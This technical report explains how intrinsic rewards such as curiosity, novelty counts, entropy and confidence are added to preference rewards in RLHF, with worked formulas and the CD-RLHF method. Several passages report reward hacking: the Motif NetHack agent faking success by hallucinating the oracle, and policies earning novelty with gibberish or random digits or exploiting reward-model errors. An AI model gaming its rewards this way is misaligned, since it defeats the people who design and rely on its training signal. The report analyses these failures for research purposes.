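# Adding an intrinsic reward to a learned preference reward when training language models

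## What are the two rewards, and why add them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the preference reward. Some researchers add a second reward, which they compute from the language model itself without raters or an answer key, for instance from how unfamiliar its output is or how uncertain its predictions are. They then train the model on the sum. The added reward is called the intrinsic reward, and the preference reward is then the extrinsic one.

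The idea of learning a reward from preferences predates its use on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring a learner's goal from comparisons of its behaviour. This approach is attractive because designers struggle to write a good numerical reward for a complicated task, and a learner can score well on a bad one without doing the task.

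### Text as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the standard way to apply this framework to text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the action is the next token. The language model is the policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Appending the chosen token fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's probabilities.

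The reward is usually zero for every token except the last, which gets a single score for the whole answer. A 300-token summary, for example, gets 299 zeros and one score.

### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to an update

The reward model gets its scores from the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write for two answers A and B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

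where r is the score. Suppose raters prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. The formula reproduces those odds when A's score exceeds B's by the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Scores of 2.39 and 1.00 would do, and so would 12.39 and 11.00. Only the gap matters, so a preference reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

Training then turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better an answer or token did than expected. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens with a negative one become less probable. The two common algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. It also clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It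 samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average from each score, so four answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of −2, −1, 0 and +3. Common versions then divide by the spread of the group's scores, which has consequences for any sum of rewards.

Neither algorithm uses information about where a reward came from, so any number a developer adds to the reward before the advantages are computed shapes the policy in the same way as a human preference.

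### The sum

With an intrinsic reward included, the training objective is to maximise

E[R(x, y) + η I(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. R is the preference reward, I is the intrinsic reward, and η (eta) sets how much a unit of I counts relative to a unit of R. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train on a sum of this form, with an I that is larger at unfamiliar points in the text.

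In a made-up example, an answer has R = 1.5 and I = 2, with η = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The policy gives the answer about 55 times the probability that the reference model does, a log difference of 4. The total is 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.5, so the bonus exactly offsets the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes applying the reward model's score at the end of the answer and the KL penalty at each token, based on the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that token. An intrinsic reward can follow either schedule. The usual reason for the penalty, which the textbook also gives, is that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*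 (2025), on the intuition that its style is worth staying close to.

The KL penalty does more than hold the policy back, though. Written out, it has two parts:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y|x)]

H is entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which grows as the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The other part pulls the policy towards answers that the reference model finds likely. Rafailov and colleagues write the RLHF objective as the sum of a reward, a reference term and an entropy bonus.

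The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so a garbled answer earns as much of it as a brilliant answer of the same probability. It therefore fits the definition of an intrinsic reward, with β as its weight. Ordinary preference training already optimises the sum of human judgement and an intrinsic reward, even without a curiosity bonus. Some training recipes also add a separate entropy term. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes PPO and GRPO baselines that use one on top of the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

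The standard objective contains a bonus for variety, but it has little effect because β is usually small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that when a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the best policy under the objective gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the preference shares to the 10th power or higher. In the example of the 80/20 summaries, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both summaries equal probability. The 4-to-1 preference then becomes odds of 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the policy produces the majority's favourite 99.9999% of the time.

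Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this, although removing it altogether would make things worse, because the best policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. Their algebra does show that β controls both variety and the pull towards the reference model, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also gets a stronger pull. They therefore give entropy its own coefficient, α. With α = 1 and a neutral reference model, an 80/20 preference stays 80/20. They did not go that far in their experiments, because quality fell at high settings and the best results came at intermediate ones. One possible reason is noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and if much of that is random error, some sharpening towards the majority corrects for it.

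### Where the two words come from

Psychologists first distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic motivation. Following Ryan and Deci, Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, defines extrinsic motivation as doing something for an externally supplied reward, such as a prize or a salary, and intrinsic motivation as doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, expressed curiosity as a numerical reward. His system paired a controller with a world model that predicted what would happen next, and the reward at each step was the external reward plus the change in the reliability of those predictions. An earlier version rewarded prediction error itself, which fails in a noisy world because noise stays unpredictable and the controller keeps returning to it. The later version avoids this problem by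 rewarding improvement in the predictions. In a test world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that adding an intrinsic reward to an external one can help an agent learn a hard task. Their simulated playroom held a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that switched music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent received external reward only when the monkey cried out, which took 14 actions in the right order. It also received an intrinsic reward for changes in light or sound that it had failed to predict, and this reward shrank as its predictions improved. The agent learned the light switch early and the monkey last, reusing the easier skills on the way. Averaged over 100 repetitions, it did clearly better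 than an agent with only the external reward. However, the designers had chosen which events counted as interesting, and earning the external reward required exactly the skills for producing those events.

Barto admits that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are hard to distinguish formally. An animal's reward signals all arise inside its brain, whatever triggers them. For language models, a workable distinction is based on what the reward depends on. A reward is extrinsic if it depends on a judgment of the answer by people, by a reward model standing in for them, or by a checker. Intrinsic rewards are computed from the learner's own predictions, uncertainty, history or built-in norms.

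### Preference training narrows the answers

Researchers most often justify adding I in RLHF as a remedy for lost variety, which can affect whether a model solves a problem as well as its style. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that only coordinate methods will solve, where 60% of the preferred samples use synthetic geometry. A policy sharpened towards the majority may use synthetic geometry on every attempt and so never solve the problem.

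Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. In 2025, Sun and colleagues measured this loss by sampling ten answers per prompt and calculating the fraction of word sequences that were distinct. For summaries from Gemma-2B, a small open model, the fraction was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers, the step before RLHF) and 0.21 after RLHF. For the larger Gemma-7B, it fell from 0.36 to 0.12. On a set of general instructions, the drop for Gemma-2B was much smaller, from 0.19 to 0.17, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the task.

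Newer work makes it less clear that preference training deserves most of the blame. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how far apart the answers lay in meaning. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy straight on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks of correctness. The figures are percentages of the original base model's diversity:

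| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out reasoning first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than DPO did in both lines. The lines are not independent, since Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, but fine-tuning on broader data then recovered a median 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the drop on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions.

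Other papers report similar or stronger results. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers already converge after supervised fine-tuning, and that base models converge too under certain prompts, which suggests that the tendency exists before any training on preference data. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that the number of functionally different answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not collapse after 1,000 steps of DPO or GRPO, and sometimes rose. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had less variety to lose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is meant to match.

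A novelty bonus added during preference training therefore targets a real loss of variety, but the loss differs a lot by task and may have happened mostly at an earlier stage. If so, the bonus could still help, since variety came back in the Instruct line, but it would be restoring variety that the preference reward had not removed.

### One score at the end gives little guidance

The other motive is older and comes from the playroom. When reward arrives only at the end, the learner must find a good sequence by chance before it can learn from one. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of reasoning steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, about 1.2% of attempts succeed. A GRPO group of eight attempts contains no success about 91% of the time. Every answer in such a group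 scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from it.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, or adding an entropy bonus makes attempts more varied, but doesn't steer them toward anything in particular. An intrinsic reward can specifically reward attempts that differ from earlier ones, and it can be given at every token.

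This argument is strongest for tasks with right and wrong answers. A reward model gives every answer a graded score, so some answer in the group nearly always scores higher than the rest. Credit assignment is still a problem, because one score for 300 tokens does not identify the tokens that earned it, and the reward model can only score answers that the policy produces. Extra rewards along the way also tend to reinforce behaviour that usually accompanies success but is worth nothing on its own, a drawback that Kaufmann and colleagues describe for reward shaping in general.

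## What can an intrinsic reward measure in a language model?

Whether an intrinsic reward reinforces anything useful depends on what it measures. Most candidate measures come from work on agents in video games and mazes, where researchers wanted to reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar places or learning how its surroundings behave. While a language model writes an answer, the only thing that changes is the text, so several of these measures mean something different for language models.

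### The measures and their formulas

Curiosity rewards are often prediction errors. The agent takes action a_t in state x_t and arrives at x_{t+1}, and a separate network, the forward model, tries to predict the arrival. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the surprisal of what actually followed:

I = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here φ converts the raw observation into a shorter list of features. The reward is large when the forward model gave the outcome a low probability. The choice of features matters. Forward models that predicted raw pixels did badly in every game the team compared, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error.

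Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, learn φ from the agent's own actions. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) trains a network to guess which action led from one state to the next, so the features have no reason to encode anything unrelated to those actions. Up to a scaling factor, the reward is the squared error of the forward model's prediction φ̂ in this feature space:

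I = ½ ‖φ̂(x_{t+1}) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

In text, training a network to identify the action doesn't require it to learn useful features, because the action is a token and the next state ends with that token. The network can read the last token without learning anything about meaning. An ICM for text has to get useful features from another source, such as the language model's internal layers.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward that doesn't depend on predicting the future. Random network distillation (RND) uses a network f with fixed random weights. A second network, f̂, is trained to reproduce f's output on everything the agent has seen, and the reward is the remaining error, I = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The outputs of f are meaningless, but f̂ matches them better on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error indicates an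 unfamiliar input.

Counting is more direct. If the agent has visited a state N times, it gets 1/√N, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did. Exact counts are useless for long answers, which almost never repeat word for word. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore infers a pseudo-count from a density model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible state. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives a compact form of it:

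N̂ ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

ρ is the probability of the state before the density model trains on it once more, and ρ′ is the probability afterwards. If an answer goes from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 5 and the bonus is 1/√5, or 0.45. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) warns that pseudo-counts are hard to approximate in practice, because they need a powerful density model and strict online updating. A language model is already a powerful density model of text, which removes part of the obstacle, but it would still have to learn from the policy's answers as they appear.

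Embedding distance measures how much an answer differs from other answers to the same prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. A simple reward for answer i is the average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over the other answers j, where e_i is the embedding of answer i. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so an answer earns less for being similar to the others. This should reward a different idea more than a different wording, provided the embedding network distinguishes the two.

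Policy entropy, which the KL penalty already contains, has this value at each position s in the text:

H = −Σ_v π(v|s) log π(v|s)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the entropy doesn't depend on which token the policy then samples. Yang and colleagues report that entropy is higher at tokens where the policy plans a solution or changes direction than at tokens where it carries out a step. Much of the effect of an entropy bonus applied equally at every position therefore falls on positions with little to explore.

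Confidence rewards turn this around and favour concentrated probability. The simplest is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote:

I = (1/T) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where T is the number of tokens. Developers use confidence as a sign that an answer is right, and some train on it with no other reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may suit pretrained language models better than novelty does, since novelty is hard to define for a model that has already read so much.

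Calculating information gain requires a list of hypotheses. If q gives their probabilities before an observation and p gives them afterwards, the gain is Σ p log₂(p/q). An observation that rules out two of four equally likely hypotheses gives a gain of one bit. Computing this for a large density model is usually impractical, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* approximates it by the prediction gain, log(ρ′/ρ), where ρ and ρ′ are the model's probabilities for a state before and after it trains on that state. For familiar states, this is about 1/N̂, where N̂ is the estimated number of visits. After 100 visits the prediction gain is about 0.01, while a count bonus of 1/√N̂ is 0.1. The paper concludes that bonuses proportional to information gain produce too little exploration compared with count bonuses.

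A more basic difficulty for a language model is specifying what the hypotheses are about. Sampling an answer teaches the model nothing about the outside world unless it receives feedback, such as a test result or a rater's verdict. One proposal takes the hypotheses to be about people's preferences.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it observes later. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the observation at the end. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Empowerment cannot guide a language model if the observation is the text itself. Each sequence of tokens produces a different text, so empowerment is always at its maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is about 15.6 bits per token at every point until the answer ends, and a constant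 reward does not change the policy. Empowerment could be useful only if the observation were something outside the answer, such as the user's reply.

### Three answers to one question

The example below uses made-up figures for three possible answers to the prompt "How can a city cut traffic?" Surprisal here is the average of −log π over the policy's own tokens, and N is the number of times the answer appeared earlier in training (399, 3 and 0). The count bonus uses N + 1 so that a new answer gets a finite reward.

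| Answer | Probability per token | Surprisal | 1/√(N + 1) | Embedding distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run more buses. | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| Stagger school hours. | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.61 |
| Buses purple of seven. | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −6.91 |

All three novelty measures rank the gibberish first and the buses last, and confidence reverses the order. With these definitions, surprisal and confidence are the same number with opposite signs, so they would cancel out if both were added with equal weight. Counts and confidence are less closely related, because a model can give a highly probable answer to a prompt it has never seen. When a prompt is repeated, however, rewards based on counts and confidence favor different answers, because the policy samples its most probable answers most often and their counts rise fastest.

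Suppose a reward model scores the bus answer 1.5, the school answer 1.2 and the gibberish −3.0. If a developer adds surprisal with weight η, the bus answer has the highest total while η is below about 0.22, the school answer between 0.22 and 0.79, and the gibberish above that. Only the preference reward separates an original idea from noise, and only while η is small enough. If the developer adds confidence instead, the bus answer has the highest total at any weight.

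So neither sign is correct for this reward in every case. A developer might reward novelty if they think the policy has narrowed too far, or confidence if they think its probable answers are its best ones. Yang and colleagues describe a method called DACE that penalises certainty on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones.

### Novelty, noise and the television

There is decent evidence that these rewards track novelty in games. The RND team trained f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of that digit f̂ trained on, the lower its error on new ones, just as a count-based bonus would fall. The team also trained agents on the RND reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21.

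Novelty also coincided with progress in most games in the large-scale study. Agents trained only on prediction error, with ICM-style features, collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, though in some games they did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at placing new sights along the path to success. Losing a life also sends the agent back to the familiar start of the game, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. Nobody has arranged possible texts so that novelty leads to good answers. Far more strings are gibberish than good answers, and the gibberish is less familiar.

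Prediction error can also be high for reasons other than novelty. Besides a shortage of similar training examples, which does relate to novelty, Burda and colleagues list three causes in the RND paper: randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best predictor.

Schmidhuber's earlier reward for prediction error had trouble with randomness. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that never leaves a television showing white noise because it can never predict the next frame. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. They also point out that agents that count visited states have the same problem, because every frame of noise is a new state.

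ICM is supposed to solve this by excluding from its features anything the agent's actions don't influence. RND removes randomness from the prediction target, since f always gives the same output for the same input. Schmidhuber's reward for improvement in prediction would also work, but according to the RND paper, such methods need a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

The ICM remedy assumes that the noise comes from outside the agent. If the agent is the source of the randomness, it can earn reward without making progress, as the large-scale study showed in a 3D navigation task. A language model is always the source of the randomness in its text. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise its token-level novelty score by writing incoherent text.

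Coherent text can also earn a high surprisal reward. A policy that ends every answer with eight random digits earns about 27 bits of surprisal from them. The same eight digits almost never come up twice, so a bonus based on counts of whole answers would hardly shrink. The digits are meaningless, but a reader could easily take them for a reference number. A confidence reward has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise its average log-probability by repeating a sentence it has already written.

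### The alarm

A better-designed novelty measure might avoid such traps. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) look for failures that remain even when an agent optimises its reward perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with a display and an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. Playing keeps the display on but never reveals the answer. The display responds to button presses with digits and colours, partly at random, under a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes if it rings.

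Inspecting is strictly more informative than playing, because an agent that inspected can produce a realistic record of playing, but not the reverse. It copies down what the alarm did and, since it has the rule, generates the display's output with coin flips. An agent that played can only guess the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent, and the guess will be wrong half the time.

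The count reward is nevertheless higher for playing. There are four possible observations, and each time the agent sees one it earns 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has seen that observation before. After an inspection nearly every observation is the same blank, while an active display keeps producing several different ones. The paper's bounds imply that over 100 steps an agent earns at most 22 if it inspects and at least 24 if it plays in the best way. Over 10,000 steps these bounds are 202 and about 279. For any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips the inspection.

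Surprise leads to the same choice. Both modes yield two bits on average at the start. After that, the random colour on an active display yields one bit each time it appears, and a blank display yields none. This is the noisy TV again, except that here the agent has an exact description of the noise and nothing left to learn about it. Empowerment also favours playing, but because the buttons still change the digit on an active display.

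Rewarding the entropy of visited states doesn't help either. In a separate three-state example, every optimal policy under that reward moves to an uninformative random state and stays there.

Rewards for changes in belief do better. Here the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and earns reward when an observation changes those probabilities from q to p. Viteri and colleagues test four such rewards on the alarm, and all four favour inspection when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A second example separates them. The agent can learn four independent fair bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The totals follow from the formulas:

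| Reward for a change from q to p | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, Σ p log₂(p/q) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier, Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, Σ abs(p − q) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour learning less at each step, because several small changes of belief give a larger total reward than one large change. With information gain and the Brier reward, the expected total depends only on the final probabilities, so the agent gains nothing by learning in smaller steps.

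Viteri and colleagues prove that these two rewards give a higher total to every strict gain in information. They assume that the possible worlds, actions and observations are finite in number, that the agent starts with nonzero probability on every world, and that the rewards are summed over unlimited time without discounting. The alarm breaks the first condition because it has infinitely many possible delays. Without discounting, every policy there eventually gains the same two bits of information, so the reward doesn't favour inspection, although it does with discounting or over any fixed number of steps.

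These results describe optimal policies in small constructed environments. Nobody trained a language model, or any other network, to get them, and a real training run may never reach the optimum. Information gain also needs explicit probabilities over possible worlds, which a language model in ordinary preference training doesn't have. The alarm example does show that novelty bonuses don't fail only because of imperfect predictors or insufficient training, since an agent that exactly optimises the count, surprise or empowerment reward still chooses the display.

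### When does a reward count as intrinsic?

Two well-known papers use the word "intrinsic" for rewards that look more like preference rewards. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that describes events in short messages. They asked the language model Llama 2 which message it preferred in each of many pairs, and fitted a score r to its choices with the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF uses. They set scores below a threshold to zero and divided the rest by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in that episode. They called the result an intrinsic reward and trained the agent either on it alone or on a weighted sum of it and the game's own reward.

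An agent trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score. Training on the sum of the two rewards did better still, but it went wrong on a task where the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The game recorded a success about 30% of the time, although the agent almost never went past the first level. It got these successes by killing a particular monster and eating the corpse, which made it hallucinate until a passing creature looked like the oracle. An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not learn this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when added. Rewording the prompt to Llama 2, with nearly the same meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon as intended.

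Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, use a second language model to mark the good and bad parts of an answer. In their example, a policy that has to write positive film reviews produces a sentence that praises the "breathtaking visuals" and then complains that the "story falls flat". A sentiment classifier gives the whole sentence −2, at its last token. The critic model gives +1 to each of the two quoted words of praise and −1 to each of the three quoted words of complaint. With the critic's weight at 0.2, the total is −2 + 0.2 × (2 − 3) = −2.2. The placement of the rewards matters more than the small change in the total, because it gives the policy separate feedback on the praise and the complaint. With GPT-2 as the policy, 59% of continuations of negative prompts were positive when both rewards were used, compared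 with 54% with the classifier's reward alone.

Cao and colleagues call the critic's points intrinsic to distinguish them from the environment's extrinsic reward, and they draw the critic inside the agent, next to the policy. But they write that the extrinsic reward is the real measure of performance and that the critic should agree with it, so the added reward serves no separate goal. In an earlier version of the work, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), the critic's points alone reduced toxic language more than the extrinsic reward alone did. The critic is acting as a second judge of the text, since a novelty bonus could hardly produce that result.

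The word "intrinsic" could refer to a signal's density, purpose or source. Density doesn't define it, because human annotators can also mark individual steps, and some novelty methods give one number for a whole answer. Purpose doesn't define it either. Many intrinsic rewards are meant to help an agent reach an extrinsic goal, but so are the critic's points, and a model trained only on its own confidence has no other goal to serve.

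The remaining way to define an intrinsic reward is by its source. The large-scale curiosity study does this, defining intrinsic rewards as those the agent generates itself. Where to draw the agent's boundary is partly a choice, as Cao and colleagues' diagram illustrates, so a test is useful. If we replace an answer with a worse one that is equally probable, equally unfamiliar and equally far from its neighbours, a novelty or confidence reward stays the same, while a judgement of quality falls.

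This report therefore keeps its earlier definition, which classifies a reward by its source. A judgment of an answer's quality is extrinsic even when it comes from an AI model or arrives at every token. Motif's learned score is thus an extrinsic reward from AI feedback, and only the division by the message count is intrinsic. Cao and colleagues' critic is also extrinsic, even in the experiments where Llama 2 served as both policy and critic, because the critic was a frozen copy that judged the answer using written instructions. A moral reward computed from a norm that the model is meant to hold is harder to classify. It depends on what the answer contains, but this report counts it as intrinsic because the norm is part of the learner's design and nobody assesses the particular answer.

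## How does curiosity-driven RLHF compute and train on the sum?

Curiosity-driven RLHF (CD-RLHF) adds an ICM-style prediction error to the preference reward as a bonus. Sun and colleagues at Baidu presented it at ACL in July 2025. They wanted to restore some of the variety that preference training removes, without lowering the reward model's scores. One normalisation step largely determines what the bonus rewards.

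### From a sampled answer to a bonus

As in ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores the finished answer, and a KL penalty applies at each token. Sun and colleagues use the term "extrinsic reward" for the score minus the penalty.

The curiosity module represents the text before and after each new token using hidden states from the reference model. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces at each position. A small encoder network φ transforms the hidden state. A second small network, the forward model, takes the transformed hidden state and the policy's embedding of the chosen token, and predicts the transformed hidden state one token later. The size of its error is the raw bonus.

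The policy receives this bonus only at tokens that were not its most likely choice. Sun and colleagues reason that there is little to explore at a position where one continuation is much more likely than the others. About 20% of tokens qualify, and the rest get a bonus of zero.

The next step is whitening, which subtracts the mean of the bonuses and divides by their spread. The result is then multiplied by η, which was 0.04 for the Gemma models, 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.06 or 0.04 for Llama-3.2-1B depending on the task. Here is a made-up summary of five tokens, where whitening uses the mean and standard deviation of the five bonuses:

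| Token | Most likely choice? | Prediction error | Bonus | Whitened | Times η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | yes | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| asks | yes | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| about | yes | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| funding | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | +0.08 |
| options | yes | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

After whitening, the predictable tokens have a small negative reward instead of zero. The last token, "options", also receives the reward model's score, so if that score is 0.90, its total is 0.88 before the KL penalty.

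Generalised advantage estimation turns these rewards into advantages by comparing what follows each token with what the critic predicted. In these runs, the weight on a later prediction error shrinks by 5% for each token of distance. PPO then uses the advantages to update the policy. The critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model, learns to predict the new totals, including the bonuses. The forward model trains on the same answers, so its error should decrease on the kinds of text the policy writes often.

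In the public code, ernie-research's *CD-RLHF*, setting η to zero gives ordinary RLHF, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the bonus fairly well.

### What is left to predict?

The chosen token determines the next state of the text, and the forward model receives that token as an input. The reference model is frozen, so the longer text determines its hidden state. A large enough predictor with access to the full text could therefore reduce the prediction error to zero.

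The remaining error comes from the limits of the forward model. The reference model computes each hidden state from all the earlier tokens, using a billion parameters or more. The forward model has two layers, and its input is one hidden state and one token. It can only learn to approximate how the reference model will represent the extended text, and the approximation should work best on examples like those in its training. Randomness therefore doesn't cause the error, but missing information and imperfect training still do, and neither depends on novelty. For example, if a pronoun refers to something 40 tokens back, the single hidden state may not contain the information the forward model needs, and the policy could keep receiving a bonus for such pronouns however common they are.

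This makes CD-RLHF a close relative of random network distillation, which also measures how badly a trained network imitates a fixed one. Both have some protection against the noisy TV problem. If a policy writes random digits, the forward model only has to predict each digit's effect on the hidden state, which it can learn, rather than the digit itself. The protection is incomplete because about nine in ten random digits are not the policy's most likely choice, so they can still earn intrinsic reward from any remaining prediction error.

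If the encoder φ trains on the loss that Sun and colleagues print, it can reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every text the same encoding. This is possible because φ produces both the input to the prediction and its target, and the loss contains only the prediction error. Pathak and colleagues guarded against this by also training their features to identify the agent's action, which CD-RLHF does not do. A low learning rate (0.00001 by default in the public code) and a single pass through the data may keep the encoder from collapsing in this way in practice. But whitening would make a partial collapse hard to notice, because it scales small errors back up to a normal size.

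### What whitening does to the total

Sun and colleagues write that they normalise the intrinsic rewards "at each time step along the trajectory", where a trajectory is one answer. They don't define which tokens the mean covers, although this choice changes what the policy is trained to do. The wording suggests the tokens of a single answer, but many implementations of whitening use a whole batch. The instructions that ernie-research published with the code cover how to set the predictor's learning rate, η and the rule about likely tokens, but they don't mention whitening, so a reader would have to check the training code.

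If the mean is taken within one answer, the whitened bonuses always sum to zero, as they do in the table. A novel answer therefore gets the same total bonus as a predictable one.

The bonus can still affect training, because PPO credits a token only with the rewards that arrive at that token or later. In an answer of T tokens, suppose the policy picks an unusual token at position t and its raw bonus rises by 1. The mean rises by 1/T, so every token in the answer loses 1/T. The loss on the earlier tokens doesn't count against the choice. The loss on the remaining T − t + 1 tokens does, which leaves

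1 − (T − t + 1)/T = (t − 1)/T

This assumes a fixed spread and an accurate critic. In a summary of 35 tokens, the average length of the preferred summaries in the data, an unusual first token gains nothing, the 18th gains about half a unit, and the last gains nearly a full unit. Whitening within an answer would therefore encourage variety in how summaries end much more than in how they begin. This is strange for a diversity bonus, since the opening words often determine what a summary is about.

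Now suppose the mean covers a whole batch. An answer's total bonus becomes

T × (m − μ) / σ

where m is the average raw bonus per token in this answer, μ is the average over the batch and σ is the standard deviation. Say that 20% of the batch's tokens earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so that μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4. An answer with 30% unusual tokens then earns an average of 0.25 per token. Over 35 tokens, with η = 0.04, this adds 0.35 to the answer's reward, and over 70 tokens it adds 0.70. An answer with only 10% unusual tokens loses the same amounts. Under this version, novelty does raise an answer's total, but unusual answers also gain from being longer and predictable ones from being shorter.

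Both versions remove information about absolute size. If every prediction error shrinks by a factor of ten, ordinary whitening restores the original scale. As a result, the bonus as a whole doesn't fade during training, although Sun and colleagues argue that curiosity fades as the forward model improves. A familiar token can still earn less than an unfamiliar one.

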